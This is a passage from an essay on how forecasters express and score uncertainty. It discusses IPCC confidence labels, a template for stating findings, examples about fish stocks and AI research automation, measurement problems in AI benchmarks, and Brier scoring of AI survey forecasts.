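| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The low scores for "medium confidence" are partly due to how answers were marked. Experts gave wider ranges when confidence was medium, and moved them towards 50%. Reading "likely, medium confidence" as 55–85% reasonably allows for doubt about the model, but Kause and colleagues count that answer as wrong because 55% is below the IPCC's 66% minimum for "likely". The results still show that two specialists can infer quite different probabilities from the same pair of labels.

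Under the guidance, authors should preferably report only the terms "limited evidence" and "low agreement" when both apply, without adding a confidence level. Only 12% of the experts declined to choose a level in that case.

Janzwood (2020) counted the labels in three IPCC special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, land and the ocean, and interviewed 14 authors and officials. Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the uncertainty terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Terms for evidence and agreement were common in the chapters, but the summaries contained almost none, and they also left out nearly all the low-certainty findings. One author explained that governments approve the summary and can reasonably ask why scientists are reporting things they don't know.

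When a model omits a process and nobody can bound the effect, the guidance tells authors to describe that process in terms that the summaries drop. The omission is therefore likely to stay in the chapter, where few policymakers will see it.

The interviewees also disagreed about what the scales mean. One author treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing similar levels of trust, but most regarded confidence as a separate judgement about the models or the finding. A team projecting the future of glaciers avoided likelihood terms and chose "medium confidence" because its models were fairly simple, but a member admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Authors worked under severe time pressure and sometimes left the labels until the end.

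Janzwood suggests that each chapter team decide at the start how it will turn evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and publish its rules. This would take little work, and readers could see whether teams' labels differ because of the evidence or because of the teams' habits. The interviews covered few physical scientists, who use likelihood terms most, so the confusion may be smaller or different among them.

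### A template for the finding

Since summaries tend to lose caveats that stand alone, the omission should travel with the finding. This template keeps them together:

> [Measure] in [place or setting] will [change by at least this much] by [date], if [assumptions] ([label, with any probability range]). The forecast leaves out [missing process], which would probably make the [outcome] [larger, smaller, earlier or later]. [One observation] would raise the label to [level], and [another] would lower it to [level].

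Here is a bad sentence about fish:

> Climate change will likely reduce fish stocks by about 19% by 2100, although considerable uncertainty remains.

The sentence gives no emissions scenario or starting date. "Fish stocks" suggests the fish available to fleets, but the 19% is a model average for all animals in an unfished ocean. Nobody has calculated a probability to justify "likely", and "considerable uncertainty" would be true of almost any forecast for 2100. With the template, it becomes:

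> If emissions stay very high, the total weight of animals in an unfished ocean will be at least 10% lower in the 2090s than in the 1990s (medium confidence). The models leave out the evolution of heat tolerance, which would probably make the decline smaller. The label would rise to high if simulations that separate warming from fishing reproduced past changes in biomass, and fall to low if evidence showed that evolution could cancel half of the decline.

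The AI example has a different fault:

> If current trends continue, AI could plausibly automate AI research by 2027.

No outcome could prove this wrong. If 2027 passes without automation, the forecaster can reply that it was only plausible, or that the trends did not continue. A better version is:

> If nobody deliberately slows AI research, a leading company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 (about as likely as not, 35–61%; low confidence). The trends behind this estimate leave out most vague, unsupervised work, and including it would probably make the date later. If measurements in 2027 show that AI's contribution to research is still growing as it did in 2026, the range will move towards 60–75%. If that growth has stopped, the range will move towards 10–20%.

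The last two ranges come from the same calculation as the 35–61%, which combined the chance of the milestone with and without continued growth. An author who calculates a probability this way also works out what would change it.

Both rewrites are much longer than the originals. Where there is room for only one line, forecasters can note the omission in the brackets, as in "medium confidence; evolution not included". Some readers will still miss the note, as journalists missed the heading on the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table, but an editor who copies the label will probably copy the note too.

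### How the International AI Safety Report expresses certainty

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its chapter on capabilities by 2030 does not use a defined scale of confidence or likelihood, and its glossary does not define either word.

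Bengio and colleagues' main term is "plausible". They apply it to AI progress slowing or stopping, continuing at its present rate, or accelerating dramatically, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research. They illustrate these paths with four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If progress stalls, capabilities barely change. AI systems resemble useful assistants if progress slows, expert collaborators if it continues at its present rate, and human-level remote workers if it accelerates. None of the scenarios has a probability, and Bengio and colleagues find little expert consensus about which path is most likely.

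The probabilities in the chapter come from surveys. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled general forecasters. Bengio and colleagues report these numbers without adopting either as their own assessment.

Leaving the scenarios unranked was defensible because, according to the chapter, there is minimal empirical understanding of research feedback. The IPCC would express this as limited evidence and low agreement. But "plausible" could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance. People interpret even "very likely" differently, so they are unlikely to agree on what a vaguer word means.

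A confidence scale would also have let the authors show which parts of their forecast they were sure of. They write that most experts expect AI to keep improving, so they could have assigned high confidence to the direction of change and left its speed unrated.

The chapter also shows why a conditional finding needs some judgement of how likely its condition is. Bengio and colleagues calculated that if the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time kept doubling every seven months, systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. METR's 80% time horizon had already reached 4 hours in early 2026. The arithmetic was correct, but the chapter included no estimate of how likely the trend was to speed up.

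### What to publish with an AI forecast

A well-worded forecast can still depend on incompatible measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems. Costa had set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Costa identifies four ways that deriving a dated forecast from measurements can fail.

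| Failure | What it means | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured missingness | The gaps in the data follow a pattern | Disclose the gaps and put bounds on their effect |
| Protocol dependence | Scores change with the tools, computing budget or method of marking | Show how scores vary, using equal budgets |
| Benchmark drift | The test itself changes | Run old and new versions on the same systems |
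| Source dependence | Most results come from one organisation | Get independent repeats and test forecasts on past data |

The first failure is severe for anyone predicting capability from training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the trained model private, 19 had no public estimate of training compute. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had such an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. This matters less to a forecaster who plots time horizons against dates, because that method does not use compute estimates.

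Benchmark drift is easy to mistake for research feedback. METR has published two versions of its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the scores of seven systems on both:

log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With that slope, four doublings on the old test correspond to 4.8 on the new one, so a 16-fold increase becomes a 28-fold increase. A doubling time of six months becomes five, although the AI systems are the same. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without adjusting them might conclude that progress had accelerated. The slope is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the 16-fold increase could become anything from 17-fold to 47-fold.

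For source dependence, Costa counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. One way to express this concentration is to square each source's share of the results, add the squares and divide 1 by the total:

1 / 0.542 = 1.85

The evidence is therefore about as varied as if slightly fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Costa's systems are a selected sample, so a different selection would change the exact figure, but the warning against counting METR's results as many independent confirmations would probably still apply.

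Costa proposes that forecasters publish at least six things:

1. The exact outcome they are forecasting and the systems it covers.
2. The test and its version, any changes to its questions, and the method for linking versions.
3. The model, the software and tools around it, the method of marking and the computing budget.
4. The systems for which they have both the predictor and the outcome, and their assumptions about missing data.
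5. The sources, how far these depend on one another, and any independent repeats.
6. A fixed procedure for testing the forecast on past data, including how to score it after a test changes.

This list is good for finding faults in the data, but forecasters could disclose all six items without mentioning that their model omits research feedback. The seventh item should be the missing process and the likely direction of its effect.

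### When to revise a label

The template names observations that would change the label, so the natural time to revise the label is when one of them occurs. A fixed review date is also useful because evidence often arrives in small pieces, none of which seems important enough alone to prompt a revision. A yearly review may be too infrequent for AI, but for fisheries, a review after each new round of model runs is probably enough.

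Authors should keep the old label in its original wording, date the new one, and note whether the data, the model or their own judgement changed. The AI Futures Project's revisions involved all three, and readers could separate them only because the forecasters had explained their reasons. A forecaster who replaces "by the end of 2027" with "by mid-2028" has made a second forecast and must still be scored on the first.

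Once modellers add the missing process, the label should rise if there is evidence for the strength they gave it, or if the finding holds across the whole plausible range of strengths. A guess alone is not enough, because it replaces doubt about the model's structure with doubt about a parameter.

### Score probabilities with the Brier score

The usual score for a yes/no forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

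Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

For example, Epoch AI analysed a survey about AI in 2025 in which participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The table gives their median forecasts.

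| Risk rating | Forecast | Raised? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the second question. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category. Forecasters can prepare for this by writing down what they will do if a measure disappears. A conditional forecast needs a similar rule, and the usual one is to score it only if its condition holds.

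Likelihood terms are hard to score because they cover a range. If a "likely" event happens, the squared difference between forecast and outcome is anywhere from 0 to 0.12, depending on whether the author meant 100% or 66%. If it doesn't happen, the difference is between 0.44 and 1. Authors who want a useful score should therefore publish a single probability beside the word.

### Test whether confidence labels mean anything

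A confidence label isn't a probability, so it can't be put into the scoring formula. But the labels can still be checked against later research, which should overturn low-confidence findings more often than high-confidence ones if the labels are informative.

Suppose reviewers return to 80 findings after ten years and judge that later evidence has overturned 16 of the 40 labeled low confidence and 4 of the 40 labeled high confidence. The gap between 40% and 10% is 30 points, more than three times its standard error of 9 points. With only ten findings at each level, the same rates would mean four overturned at low confidence and one at high confidence. Even if the labels were meaningless, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about 15% of the time.

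The IPCC has published more than enough labels for such a test. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence labels and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical-science volume of the Fifth Assessment alone. The average confidence was close to "medium", which they considered remarkably conservative given the strong consensus that humans are changing the climate. This average doesn't show whether the IPCC was too cautious, because many of the labels concern regional details that are much less certain than the main conclusion. The case that it was too cautious would be much stronger if later research had overturned almost none of the medium-confidence findings.

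The reviewers should define "overturned" before they start and judge each finding without seeing its label. They should also check how much research each finding has received, because a weak claim about a little-studied fish may stand for decades if nobody looks at it again. Findings that share an omission can be overturned together. One discovery about evolution, for example, could overturn 20 at once, and those 20 would then count as little more than one test.

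Reviewers can check projections to the 2090s against intermediate results, such as whether biomass in the 2030s is falling at the expected rate. This check tests the early part of the projection, when an omitted process like evolution has had little time to act.

### Why one good year is weak evidence

The 2025 survey also included numerical forecasts. The AI Digest website collected answers from 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and social media followers. Many had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the year-end results.

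| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

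Two of the test forecasts were almost exact, but the one for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the reasons some participants gave. Some judged the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might reveal their models were good at cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast was worse, at roughly half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value in the survey. Correcting that value and assuming revenue tripled would still have given only $19.2 billion.

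Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These percentages are a weak test of calibration, because all the ranges for a question, such as the 130 for Cybench, were checked against a single outcome.

The forecasters predicted RE-Bench well, but a year of test results did little to show whose long-range views were right. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast results on the research-related tests about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

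The earlier example of an 8-hour time horizon suggests why. Research feedback that made each doubling 10% shorter brought the twelfth doubling forward by about 29 months, but after one year the horizon would be about 35 hours with feedback and 32 without it. This 9% difference is much smaller than the forecast errors for Cybench or revenue, so a forecaster could ignore feedback and still appear very accurate.

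The long forecast also depends on whether AI that scores high on RE-Bench can automate AI research, which the tests do not measure. Epoch AI points out that a high score does not imply this, because RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly and still be wrong about automation.

A fish model that leaves out evolution can still predict next year's catch well, because evolution has almost no effect in one year. A good record with annual catches is therefore a reason to trust the model's next annual forecast, but it should hardly change the confidence label on its projection for 2090.
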